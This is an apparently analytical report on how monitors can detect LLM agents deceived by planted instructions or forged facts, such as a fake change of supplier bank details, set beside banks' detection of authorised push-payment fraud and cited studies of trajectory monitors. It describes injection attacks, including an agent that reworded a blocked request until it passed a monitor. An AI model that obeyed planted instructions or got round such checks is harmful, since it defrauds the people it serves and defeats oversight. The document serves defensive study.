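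Language models also vary their answers at random, so a difference between two runs does not by itself show a leak, and detecting one requires statistics. Xu shows that the number of reruns needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a leak that shifts the answers half as much takes about four times as many reruns to detect. The operator must also be able to change the hidden information and rerun the agent without real consequences, which is easier when the agent manages a calendar than when it manages a bank account.

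### Why a false fact leaves nothing to compare

The theorem about purpose does not cover the forged supplier email, because the accounts agent is supposed to use the supplier's account number. Comparing runs does not help much either. If the company reran the agent without the forged email, the agent would pay the old account, which would show that the payment depended on the email. But a payment would also depend on a genuine email about a change of banks.

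*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) examines this limit with a computer-checked theory of prompt injection. It compares a real agent with an ideal one that follows the same plan but reads outside text as data, never as instructions. The real agent passes if an attacker can make it do only what some outside text could also make the ideal agent do.

Suppose the task is to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If an attacker adds an instruction to pay Mallory another £1,000 and the agent obeys, the agent is flawed, because no invoice can make the ideal agent pay twice. Obeying an added instruction to change the payee to Mallory doesn't reveal this flaw, because the attacker could have put Mallory's name in the payee field and the ideal agent would have paid her too. Even a perfect defense against planted instructions would therefore leave the supplier fraud possible. Dongol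 attributes this weakness to the plan, which would need a change such as an added step to verify the payee.

A monitor faces the same problem as the ideal agent when a forged change of bank details leaves the same record as a genuine one. If the monitor uses only the record, it must either flag both or pass both. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves more generally that when a good and a bad state look the same to a monitor, the monitor cannot catch every bad state without also flagging a good one.

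A more detailed record does not necessarily solve this. The agent's reasoning and actions result from what enters the run, plus some randomness. If the emails and tool results are the same in the genuine and forged cases, everything the agent computes from them, including the activity inside the model, will have the same probability distribution in both.

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tested monitors on pairs of tasks that were identical except for one fact, which determined whether an action was authorized. Before the agent came across that fact, the monitors scored 0.48 to 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Just before the agent acted, a monitor that read the model's internal activity scored 0.94. According to Fayyazi and colleagues, this monitor detects the agent's belief that the action is unauthorized. An agent that trusts a forged email may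 have no such belief, so this kind of monitor seems better suited to detecting agents that knowingly break rules.

The same limit applies when a monitor stores the same observations for longer. Wu and colleagues prove that if everything a monitor observes over a whole series of runs has the same distribution in attacks as in harmless work, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, however capable the monitor is. If the monitor also receives evidence that appears only in attacks, it can in principle catch every attack without a false alarm.

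### How different the records must be

Real forgeries often differ a little from genuine messages. The sender's address may contain a misspelling, or the timing may be odd. Statisticians measure such differences with the total variation distance. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of records from genuine changes and $P_1$ the distribution of records from forged ones. For any set of records $B$, compare how likely a forged and a genuine change are to produce a record in the set. The largest possible gap is the total variation distance:

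$$TV(P_0,P_1) = \sup_B \,[P_1(B) - P_0(B)]$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap.

Now let $B$ be the set of records that a certain monitor flags. Its false-alarm rate is $P_0(B)$, the share of genuine changes it flags. Its miss rate is $1-P_1(B)$, the share of forged changes it passes. Adding them gives

$$P_0(B) + 1 - P_1(B) = 1 - [P_1(B)-P_0(B)] \;\geq\; 1 - TV(P_0,P_1)$$

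The false-alarm rate plus the miss rate is therefore at least 1 minus the distance. This holds for every monitor that uses only the record, whether it is a simple rule, a language model or an expert with unlimited time. Xu expresses the same bound as a balanced accuracy of at most $\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}TV$. A monitor reaches the bound if it flags exactly the records that are more likely under a forged change than under a genuine one.

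Suppose, for example, that some forged emails contain an error that genuine emails never do, while the others leave records indistinguishable from genuine ones. The distance then equals the share of forgeries with the error. One monitor flags only the records with the error. A second also flags a random 10% of the remaining records to catch more forgeries.

| Distance | Lowest possible sum of false-alarm and miss rates | Forgeries missed with no false alarms | Forgeries missed with 10% false alarms |
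|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 5% | 4.5% |

At a distance of 0, the second monitor catches 10% of forgeries and flags 10% of genuine changes, so its alarms provide no information. At 0.5, it flags 10% of genuine changes to catch another 5% of forgeries. Even at 0.95, catching every forgery in this example requires flagging every genuine change. The lower bound of 5% allows for a better monitor, but whether one can achieve it depends on how the records overlap. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how rare forgeries are.

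The distance can change because criminals choose what to send. A forger who corrects the misspelled address moves out of the detectable group. A monitor may therefore do worse against next year's forgeries than it did against last year's.

Actual monitors can also do much worse than the bound. In Xu's easiest test, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. The distance was 1, and a 20-line program caught every leak without a false alarm. Nine language models averaged a balanced accuracy of 60.9%. Xu asked seven of them, in one added sentence, whether the value was of the right type for the field, and their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. When the distance was 0, they performed at chance even with that sentence, as the theory requires. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current ones. Newer models might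 come closer to the bound but cannot exceed it.

### Which evidence each failure calls for

More instrumentation can help a monitor detect failures that leave evidence within a run, or within a series of runs it has stored, such as an extra payment ordered by a hidden instruction or a set of disclosures that together exceed what the user agreed to. The monitor must compare runs when the harm lies in how the agent's choices depend on something it should not use, as with the calendar, unless the company accepts false alarms or takes the choice away from the agent. Detecting a well-made false fact requires evidence from outside the run, such as a call to the supplier on a number the company already had, and that evidence must arrive before the payment to prevent the loss.

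Outside evidence helps only if the deceiver cannot supply it too. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests a monitor that checks whether a recipient is already known from material the agent has read. When the researchers added one line naming the attacker's recipient to flagged runs of simulated office tasks, 99% of the alarms disappeared, even though the monitor accepted only tool results as a source. A stricter rule accepts a recipient only if a lookup by the agent returned the name. This defeated the planted lines, but it would not stop an attacker who controls the source being looked up. The company's own supplier record is no safer, because the accounts agent has already entered the forged number there.

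A digital signature can prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but not that the contents are true. If a criminal has taken over the supplier's real mailbox, the email with the new account number will carry a valid signature. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an external monitor rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. It also kept agents from deleting any file outside their permitted scope in 1,350 trials. But in 31 of 42 trials modeled on the confused deputy, an agent still deleted files within that scope.

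## How well banks detect payments that the victim authorized

Banks have years of records of harmful payments that passed every permission check. They usually have less evidence than an agent's monitor would, because a bank sees the payment but not the email or phone call that persuaded the customer to make it.

### Why the usual signs of fraud disappear

Stolen credentials or an unfamiliar device can reveal unauthorized fraud, but in authorised push payment (APP) fraud the real customer logs in on their own phone. Fraud specialists told Frontier Economics that signals from the device and the customer's behavior may be weak or absent, partly because criminals manipulate victims into acting normally. One technology provider said that in some cases "your customer doesn't appear to be a victim of fraud". A bank transfer also carries less data than a card payment.

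How much a bank can detect depends on the type of scam. Comparing the payee's name with the name on the account may expose malicious redirection, but not a malicious payee scam. UK Finance reports that malicious redirection fell from over half of APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, and that malicious payee losses rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million. Investment scams often start with small payments, which make the larger ones that follow look less unusual. Romance scams involved 9.7 payments on average.

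Fraud is also hard to spot in business accounts because businesses regularly make genuine payments as large as the fraudulent ones. In 2025, invoice and mandate scams took £28.0 million from these accounts in 2,092 payments, an average of about £13,400. The £8,400 payment in the supplier example would probably not stand out.

### What banks examine instead

To find scam payments that customers authorized, banks most often compare each payment with the customer's earlier ones and look for anything unusual. Twenty firms told Frontier Economics that they had expanded their own monitoring and profiling since April 2023, making this the most widely reported measure against outgoing scam payments. One bank combines the results of 33 AI models to choose which payments its staff should discuss with customers.

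Some firms reported that after they tightened controls on large payments, criminals told victims to make several smaller ones. The average number of payments per scam claim, normally 1.7, reached 2 in July 2025. Splitting a payment defeats a check on the size of each payment, but not a check on the total a customer has sent to the same recipient.

Some banks also profile how a customer uses their device during a session, hoping to detect when a criminal is manipulating the customer. Mobile networks send banks real-time signals through a scheme called Scams Signal.

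Branch staff can see more than any of these systems. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A staff member called the police, who arrested the two people in the van. Such calls prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025, but only about 1% of scam payments took place in a branch.

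The receiving account also provides evidence of fraud. Criminals collect and move stolen money through mule accounts, whose holders may not know they are part of a crime. The receiving firm can notice when a new account suddenly takes in large sums and immediately passes them on. The sending firm cannot see this unless the receiving firm or an outside data provider shares it.

### How much of this fraud banks stop

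UK Finance publishes the main totals for 2025, from which the average losses follow:

| | Unauthorized fraud | APP fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | £703.4 million | £576.4 million |
| Cases | 3,814,128 | 248,070 |
| Average loss per case | £184 | £2,324 |
| Fraud prevented | £1.68 billion | No figure |

UK Finance's figure of £1.68 billion prevented covers only unauthorized fraud, where banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take. For APP fraud, UK Finance publishes the number of cases and payments, the losses and the money returned to victims, but not the amount prevented. One likely reason is that this amount would be hard to calculate. A customer can confirm that they did not make an unauthorized payment, but when a bank stops an authorized one, the customer may insist that it was genuine, and the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

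The closest figure to a detection rate comes from one large bank, which told Frontier Economics that in 2025 it detected 53% of the value of attempted scam payments before they went through. The bank had spent £3.6 million on hiring more staff to speak to customers and moving many fraud workers to higher grades. The 53% figure shows that banks can detect a substantial share of APP fraud, but it is self-reported and doesn't measure how many honest customers the bank interrupted. Detecting a scam also doesn't always stop it, because some customers refuse to believe the bank.

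In the first half of 2026, UK losses to APP fraud rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, while unauthorized losses fell 2% to £343.5 million, according to UK Finance figures reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). UK Finance counts scams when banks confirm them rather than when they happen, so these totals don't show whether criminals are now carrying out more APP fraud.

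### Why most alarms are false

Scam payments are rare, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest customers. Let $b$ be the base rate, $r$ the share of scam payments the detector catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Then

$$\text{false alarms per scam caught} = \frac{f\,(1-b)}{r\,b}$$

Most APP fraud goes through Faster Payments, the UK's system for near-instant bank transfers, which provides the numbers for a worked example:

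1. Frontier Economics counts about 34,700 scam payments a month through this system between October 2024 and September 2025.
2. *Monthly Statistics October* (2025), from the system's operator Pay.UK, lists 5.47 billion payments of all kinds over twelve months, or about 456 million a month. The base rate is therefore about 76 per million, or one payment in 13,000.
3. Suppose that a detector catches 60% of the scams. That is 20,820 a month.
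4. Suppose also that it flags 0.1% of harmless payments. That sounds low, but it comes to about 456,000 false alarms a month.

The detector raises about 22 false alarms for every scam it catches, so its precision is 4.4%. The two rates in steps 3 and 4 are assumptions. The table shows how the results change with the false-alarm rate if the detector still catches 60% of scams.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a month | False alarms per scam caught | Precision |
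|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.56 million | 219 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 456,000 | 22 | 4.4% |
| 0.023% | 105,000 | 5 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 46,000 | 2 | 31% |

To get down to five false alarms per scam caught, the detector must flag no more than about one in 4,400 harmless payments. Catching more scams helps much less than flagging fewer harmless payments. A detector that caught every scam but still flagged 0.1% of harmless payments would raise 13 false alarms per scam caught.

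The base rate is uncertain. Frontier Economics gives 90 scam payments per million rather than 76, probably because it leaves out standing orders and payments scheduled in advance. Single immediate payments alone averaged 389 million a month. Frontier Economics also counts only scams that victims reported within three months, which covered 84% of the reported scam payments in an earlier period. Adjusting for both would lower the ratio from 22 to about 16. Growth in ordinary payments would raise it. *Monthly Statistics March 2026* (2026) lists 521 million Faster Payments for that month, which would bring the ratio to 25 if the number of scams had stayed at 34,700. Most alarms would still be false after any of these adjustments.

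Whether a bank should accept such a ratio depends on the sums at stake. The average scam payment was £749, so at a precision of 4.4% each alarm concerns an average of about £33 of fraud. That amount has to justify the staff time and the inconvenience to honest customers, and persuading a real victim can take several calls, some of them hours long. At the same precision, the figure for CEO fraud is about £970. For purchase scams, in which victims pay for goods that never arrive, the average payment was £449 and the figure is £20. Such low figures help explain why one firm told Frontier Economics that prevention was "almost non-existent" for purchase scams and single small payments.

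Banks may be able to prevent more fraud by raising more alerts. One firm that tripled its weekly alerts (an increase of 207%) reported that the value of the fraud it prevented rose by 193%, which suggests that the extra alerts were not much worse than the old ones. The firm may previously have had too few people to review all the useful alerts it could raise. But other things probably changed in the meantime, including the number of attempted scams.

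### Scams concentrate at some receiving firms

Payments to some firms are far more likely to be scams than payments to others. Frontier Economics compared firms between April and December 2023, before the UK's refund rules took effect. As a share of the money they received, the firms with the highest rates took in 25 to 40 times as much scam money as those with the lowest. Among sending firms, the highest rates were only 12 to 14 times the lowest.

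Frontier Economics attributes the differences among receiving firms to how carefully they vet new customers, look for mule accounts and monitor incoming payments. The worst firms have since cut their rates sharply, so the gap may now be smaller. Some of the gap may also arise because criminals can choose where to open accounts but not which banks their victims use.

This matters for detection because the number of false alarms per scam caught falls as the base rate rises. If payments to a certain firm are ten times as likely as average to be scams, the detector in the worked example will raise about two false alarms per scam caught among those payments, instead of 22, assuming its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. A sending firm can use the receiving firm's scam rate without knowing anything more about the customer. However, honest customers of the risky firm will have more of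 their incoming payments questioned.

### What a view across banks adds

Stolen money usually passes through accounts at several firms, each of which sees only part of the route. One small firm told Frontier Economics that the suspected fraudsters it blocks open accounts elsewhere and come back, a problem it called "endless". Firms share little data in real time, partly because sharing benefits them only once most firms take part, and partly because it can cost small firms more than they expect to gain. *No Half Measures* (Barnett, 2025), a report for a cross-party group of UK parliamentarians, calls for a central platform for sharing data across sectors.

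Pay.UK tested network-wide fraud detection in a three-month pilot and announced the results in May 2024. Visa, Synectics Solutions and Featurespace each built models from past Faster Payments data supplied by a group of banks, then checked the payments their models flagged against known fraud. On average, the models increased fraud detection by 40%, with five false alarms for each correct one. Pay.UK estimated that this would detect more than £112 million of fraud a year. Victims lost £380.2 million to authorized push payment (APP) fraud through Faster Payments in 2023.

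The pilot used real past payments, so it did not show how many victims would have heeded a warning or how criminals would have responded. Pay.UK was promoting a new service, and its partners sell fraud detection. The announcement did not include the share of all fraud that the models caught. If the original detection rate was low, it may still be low after a 40% improvement.

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025) tested the same idea under more controlled conditions. The hub, part of an organization of central banks called the Bank for International Settlements, ran the project with the Bank of England. The project simulated a year of UK payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, 308 million transactions and 2,000 money-laundering schemes. The task was to find the accounts involved in these schemes, rather than a scam victim's payment. The simulated banks had detailed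 information about their own customers, while the payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two accounts. Every detector flagged 1% of accounts.

| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of scheme seen in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
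| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Banks that relied only on the network's scores did worse than with their own monitoring. Using both, they found 12% more illicit accounts than with their own monitoring alone, and about a quarter more for new types of scheme. The gain was largest for schemes that spread money over many accounts at several banks. It depended on the banks learning from past investigations when to rely on the network's scores.

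Hertha's 12% is probably a better guide than the pilot's 40% to how much the network view itself adds. Hertha gave both sides the same kind of model, so its gain comes from the extra data, while the pilot's gain may also reflect better models than the banks were already using. However, Hertha's figure comes from simulated crime and leaves out business accounts. Newer models could increase it. When the researchers tried a more advanced one, the payment system's score on new types of scheme more than doubled, from a low starting point.

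Hertha's detectors also had an easier base rate because they classified accounts rather than payments. In the simulation, 1% of accounts but only 0.04% of transactions were illicit. Classifying accounts also combines many weak signs before the decision to raise an alarm. When the payment system flagged the 500 riskiest accounts, only 5% of its alarms were false. When it flagged 10,000, it found 51% of the illicit accounts, but 73% of its alarms were false.

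### Late and missing labels

A fraud detector learns from past payments that someone has labeled as scams or as harmless. Hertha reports that models that learned from labeled cases found 39% of illicit accounts, compared with 6% for models that looked only for unusual patterns. Even for new types of scheme that the labels did not cover, the figures were 31% and 5%. Most unusual behavior is innocent, so a detector needs examples to learn which kinds to flag.

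In APP fraud, the labels depend on victims finding out that they were deceived. Someone who buys a phone online will notice fairly soon that it has not arrived, but an investor may believe in a fake fund for years. Refundee, a company that handles victims' claims, told Frontier Economics that many of its 594 investment cases took 18 months or longer to be reported. Its clients may not be typical, but UK Finance also says that victims can take years to realize they were deceived. The labels therefore arrive latest for investment scams, which caused £221.5 million of the losses UK Finance recorded in 2025, more than any other type.

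Until the victim reports the scam, the bank's records list the payment as harmless. A detector trained on those records learns to let similar payments pass. If it flags one, the bank may count that as a false alarm. Late reports also make detectors look better than they are. A bank that detects £50,000 out of £100,000 in known scam payments has a detection rate of 50%. If victims later report another £25,000 that it missed, the rate falls to 40%.

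Some fraudulent payments are never labeled as fraud. In a January 2025 survey for the Payment Systems Regulator, 49% of authorized push payment (APP) fraud victims had not tried to get their money back. As the most common reason, 45% of this group said they did not know they could or thought the money was gone.

Other cases are hard to label even after a complaint. Frontier Economics finds that for every 100 confirmed scams, firms reject seven claims as civil disputes, in which the customer may just have received poor goods or work. If a builder never finished a job, deciding whether he was a fraudster or just unreliable can require evidence about his intentions, which the payment record does not contain.

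### What carries over to agents

The base-rate problem also applies to agents. Nobody knows what share of agent runs involve a deception, but suppose it matched the share of scams among Faster Payments. A company with 100,000 runs a month would then have about eight harmful ones. A monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates as the detector in the worked example would catch about five of them and raise 100 false alarms. One person could review those, but a provider with a thousand times as many runs would have 100,000 false alarms a month.

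Labels will often be late or missing for agents too, because a company may not notice the harm until much later, if at all. Developers can partly avoid the wait by staging deceptions and labeling the runs themselves, as Hertha's researchers simulated criminal schemes. Monitors trained this way will be good at catching the deceptions their developers thought of, but criminals may use others.

Agents are also easier to monitor than bank customers in two ways. A company can log everything its agent reads, including the forged email, whereas a bank has to ask the victim what the caller said. The company can also rerun the agent without the email, when that is safe, to see whether it acts differently, which a bank can't do with a customer. Rerunning the agent doesn't reveal whether the email is forged, but it can show which claim someone needs to check.

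Software that looks for signs of manipulation in how a person handles a phone cannot help when an agent pays through a programming interface. The firm that holds the receiving account still has evidence, but the company running the agent usually cannot see it. For example, the company's log might contain an email announcing a new account number, while the receiving firm can see that the account was opened last week and has already been emptied twice.

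## Tests of monitors that read the whole sequence of actions

A trajectory-level monitor uses the log a company can keep of everything its agent reads and does. In tests on deceived agents, such monitors caught most of the harm caused by planted instructions, including harm that no single action revealed. There is much less evidence on harm caused by false facts. The false-alarm rates would also be a burden wherever attacks are rare.

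### Recording, linking and judging

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a monitor that works in three steps:

1. It records each tool call with its actual arguments and effects. It ignores the agent's own account of its work, which may be wrong if someone has deceived the agent.
2. It links every file, record or message the agent produces to the material the agent made it from.
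3. Before an action with outside consequences, it works out the combined effect of that action and the earlier ones, and compares this with what the user allowed.

The linking step follows a cautious rule. Write $\mathcal{L}(z)$ for the lineage of an item $z$, meaning all the material it descends from. When the agent writes a new item $z'$ using the inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, then

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \mathcal{L}(z_1) \cup \cdots \cup \mathcal{L}(z_k)$$

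The new item inherits the lineage of every input, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. The monitor is therefore unlikely to lose track of a dangerous source, but it will also link some items to sources that did not affect them.

In the supplier example, the monitor would build this chain:

| Step | What the monitor records | Lineage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the email | A text from outside the company | The email |
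| The agent changes the supplier's account number | The new number | The email |
| The agent pays £8,400 | The amount, and the account number from the supplier's record | The supplier's record, and through it the email |

A check that looked at each action separately passed all three steps. The chain of actions shows that the account number came from an outsider, so a company could hold any payment to such a number until someone confirms it. The record of where the number came from has to be kept after the run in which the agent read the email.

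Either fixed rules or a language model can judge the chain. Hossain and colleagues use rules, which added a median of 24 milliseconds per check. A language model can also judge cases for which nobody wrote a rule, but it makes more mistakes. *DriftNet* (2026), which presents another detector of this kind, cites a benchmark on which even leading models scored only 76.7% when they judged whether complete trajectories were safe. (This is an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful cases caught.)

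### What memory of earlier steps adds

Pandey and colleagues tested the value of memory with a live agent, the open model Qwen3-30B. The agent worked on a calendar task for a user who had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Each disclosure passed its own check, but several together could exceed the limit. The agent ran 60 times under each of three conditions.

| Guard | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
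|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Adds up disclosures and blocks any that would exceed the limit | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. The running total blocked none of the 60 harmless runs in either of two control groups, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.9%. A second model, Gemma-4, did not exceed the limit in any condition, so the size of the problem depends on the agent.

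The guard measured the same quantity that defined a failure in this experiment, so its perfect score shows that it worked as designed. A company would have to decide on a limit before using such a guard, and many harmful sequences have no number that a monitor can add up.

Hossain and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the monitor must track content as it moves from one item to another. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then sends to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable.

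Other scenarios involved email, calendars and shared documents, and each attack had a harmless counterpart. Hossain and colleagues then removed parts of the monitor to see how much each contributed. The table covers the 80 harmful actions that a monitor could identify as harmful only by looking at earlier steps.

| Version of the monitor | Harmful actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 | 5 of 120 |
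| Without links between items | 48 of 80 | 6 of 120 |
| Without memory of earlier steps | 16 of 80 | 3 of 120 |
| Without the user's restrictions | 30 of 80 | 15 of 120 |

The version without memory, which is close to an action-level check, missed four in five of these actions. The last row matters just as much for the supplier example, because a monitor that can follow the invoice rows still has to be given the user's rule against sending them. The company in that example has no such rule, since it wants its agent to keep account numbers up to date.

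Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions. Harmful actions then fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Both agents were small models, and the 120 attacked runs repeated 24 attack designs, so the results are less varied than those from 120 different attacks would be.

Linking related events also helps a language model. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, which combines a log of the agents' messages and tool calls with the operating system's record of programs, files and network connections. AScope joins related events into chains, ranks the chains by risk, and passes the riskiest to a language model. The model checks whether each chain fits the user's task, whether sensitive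 data reaches an untrusted destination, and whether something with low privileges gains control of something with higher privileges.

Ten staged attacks involved 72 agents, programs, files and other items. AScope identified 55 of them and wrongly flagged two others. A language model given the same policies but only the raw logs found about a fifth of the 72, and most of the items it flagged were not involved. Reconstructing whole attacks was harder, and AScope recovered 13 of 23 complete paths.

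AScope's ranking could be a weakness against patient criminals. It scores a chain as

$$\text{Score} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \gamma^{\,t_m - t_i}\, w(e_i)$$

where $w(e_i)$ is the risk of event $i$, $t_i$ is its time, $t_m$ is the time of the last event, and $\gamma$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If $\gamma$ is below 1, older events count for less. At 0.9 per day, for example, an email that the agent read three weeks before a payment would keep only 11% of its weight. The forged supplier email might then rank too low for the language model ever to see it.

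### Stopping the attack without stopping the task

A monitor can prevent every attack by blocking nearly everything, so a useful test counts completed tasks as well as prevented attacks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HARDE*, measured both for a defense with three parts. The first is a quick filter that allows low-risk actions, blocks obviously dangerous ones, and sends the rest to a language model. That model reads the trajectory so far and traces the proposed action to whatever prompted it. If it blocks the action, the third part sends the agent the reason and directs it back to the user's task. The HARDE method tunes these parts with another AI agent, which examines failures on sample tasks and rewrites one part at a time.

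In one test, a user asks an agent to upload new files to the code-sharing site GitHub. One file contains an instruction to invite a stranger as a collaborator, and the agent proposes to do so. Such an invitation is not wrong in itself, but the monitor traces it to the file rather than the user, gives it a suspicion score of 95 out of 100, and blocks it. The agent then uploads the files.

The table gives the results on AgentDyn, a benchmark with planted instructions in shopping, coding and everyday tasks. The agent was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the second and fourth rows, the monitor was Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

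| Defense | Attacks prevented | Tasks completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 92.5% | 81.6% |
| The monitor at every step, without tuning | 100% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| TS-Flow, which uses a model trained to check tool calls | 98.5% | 58.0% | 56.7% |
| HARDE | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The untuned monitor could also read the whole trajectory, so that access was not enough. Liu and colleagues attribute its failure to Qwen3-8B's short context window and poor judgment over long trajectories, which led it to block harmless actions. When they removed the attacks from the tasks, the agent completed 94% of them with HARDE, 90% without a defense and 74% with TS-Flow.

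These results probably overstate HARDE's effectiveness. Liu and colleagues tuned it on 36 cases from the same benchmark, which included the same kind of attack. Tuning advice drawn from a rather different benchmark worked less well. The undefended agent also resisted most of the attacks, which left room for an improvement of only 13 percentage points.

### Choosing which steps to read closely

Having a language model read the trajectory before every action is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses simple rules to choose which actions the model should examine. Some rules match a single action, such as a certain kind of command, and others match a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context followed by an outgoing message. As with HARDE, a language model improves the rules using earlier mistakes.

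The method was tested on recordings of agents doing simulated office work, 81 of them harmful and 68 safe.

| Actions that the language model examined | Harmful runs caught | False-alarm rate | Examinations per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Those chosen by the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Those chosen by the improved rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

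The improved rules saved 69% of the tokens and halved the false alarms, but missed more harmful runs. The model caught ten runs only when it examined everything. In five of these, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of the skipped actions were clicks in a web browser, which were logged by number, so the rules could not distinguish them by what the agent had clicked on.

The detection rates need a large correction because Zhang, Yang and Xu counted refusals by the language model's provider as detections. The provider refused some requests because the trajectories contained harmful material. For the improved rules, 14 of the 59 detections depended on a refusal. Without refusals, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, compared with 64.2% for examining everything. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it was 24.2% on a separate set of runs. Some of the harm came from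 malicious requests or careless agents, so these figures only partly measure the detection of deception.

Monitoring also adds delay. AScope took between 52 and 197 seconds to process one scenario with about 2,000 log entries, depending on the language model. A payment to a supplier can usually wait that long, but an agent that takes several actions a second cannot pause for a check before each one.

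### Honest work also acts on outside data

Real suppliers change banks, so a monitor that flags payments for having this lineage will also flag honest ones. Agents are useful largely because they read outside material and act on it, so the problem extends well beyond payments.

In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in a system that records text from outside sources and looks for it in the agent's later actions. The system blocked something in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight blocks, five stopped legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two came from confusing files with similar names, and one applied the configured rule correctly. A block does not always make a task fail, and the study did not count failed tasks.

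Matching text also misses some attacks. In one scenario, a forged note said that the user had approved the permanent deletion of emails. AGATE blocked the agent's first attempt, but the agent reworded its request and the second attempt reached the simulated mailbox. The lineage rule of Hossain and colleagues does not depend on wording, but it links honest actions to outside sources more often, so designers have to trade missed attacks against false links.

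Many benchmarks don't test whether a monitor can tell helpful outside instructions from harmful ones, because their honest tasks never require an agent to act on instructions from outsiders. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier benchmarks for this in *AgentDyn* and include helpful third-party instructions among their 60 tasks. HARDE's high completion rate on this benchmark therefore suggests that a well-tuned monitor can often make the distinction. But the harmful instructions were relatively easy to recognize when they had nothing to do with the task, like the invitation to a stranger. A harmful instruction to change a supplier's account number would probably be harder to recognize, because making such changes is part of the accounts agent's job.

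AScope did less well on AgentDojo, an older benchmark with planted instructions. It flagged 284 of the 288 runs in which an attack succeeded, but also 81 of the 357 in which the attack failed, a false-alarm rate of 22.7%. AlignmentCheck, which compares an agent's behavior with its user's goal, caught the same number of successful attacks with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. Every run contained an attack, so the false alarms were runs in which the agent read a planted instruction but did not carry it out. On this benchmark, AScope had only the agents' messages and tool calls, without the operating system's log, and often could not distinguish exposure to an attack from harm.

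Tracing the source can still make checking practical. Suppose a company pays 20,000 invoices a year and processes 200 changes of bank details, two of which are forged. A monitor that flags the first payment after every change will raise 200 alarms, and only two will be right, a precision of 1%. But an employee can call 200 suppliers in a year and could not call about all 20,000 invoices. The monitor finds the payments that depend on an unconfirmed claim, though it does not identify which emails are forged.

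### Few tests contain a plain false fact

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its benchmark with seven earlier ones by how an attack reaches the agent. Its category for outside content, such as emails and webpages, covers hidden instructions. The paper mentions false facts only under contaminated memory, along with malicious rules and triggers, and only two of the seven earlier benchmarks cover contaminated memory. An email that falsely says a supplier has changed banks, but gives no instructions, has no obvious place in this scheme.

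Liu and colleagues ran a closer test on 249 cases from Agent-SafetyBench, chosen because they test whether an agent trusts unverified information. HARDE, this time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the monitor, raised the share of attacks prevented from 69.5% to 87.3%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 86.3% to 84.7%. Liu and colleagues note that some of these attacks corrupt what the agent believes without causing an obviously unsafe action, so monitoring actions may miss them. But the language model that scored the runs was told to count an attack as successful if the agent carried out an injected instruction, so the result provides little evidence about agents that receive only a false fact.

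One scenario in the AGATE study does involve a false claim, a note in the agent's memory stating that the user has approved certain refunds indefinitely. AGATE blocked the refund in a configuration where the operator had authorized no tools in advance, because it accepts approvals only from the operator or from the software that runs the agent, never from a text. This is a good defense against false claims of approval, since the company can keep its own record of what it approved. But the company's only record of where its suppliers bank is the one the agent edits. The same configuration would have held up an honest refund until someone approved it, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much honest work it allowed.

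Monitors can also learn too narrow a definition of harm. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a language model trained to find the step at which a run becomes unsafe. In one example, the model correctly identifies the step where an agent follows an instruction in a tweet and changes network settings. In another, it labels an agent safe even though the agent submits academic work under someone else's identity, because it finds no planted instruction, data leak or damage to a system. It could approve a payment based on a forged change of bank details for the same reason.

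### Rare attacks and attackers who adapt

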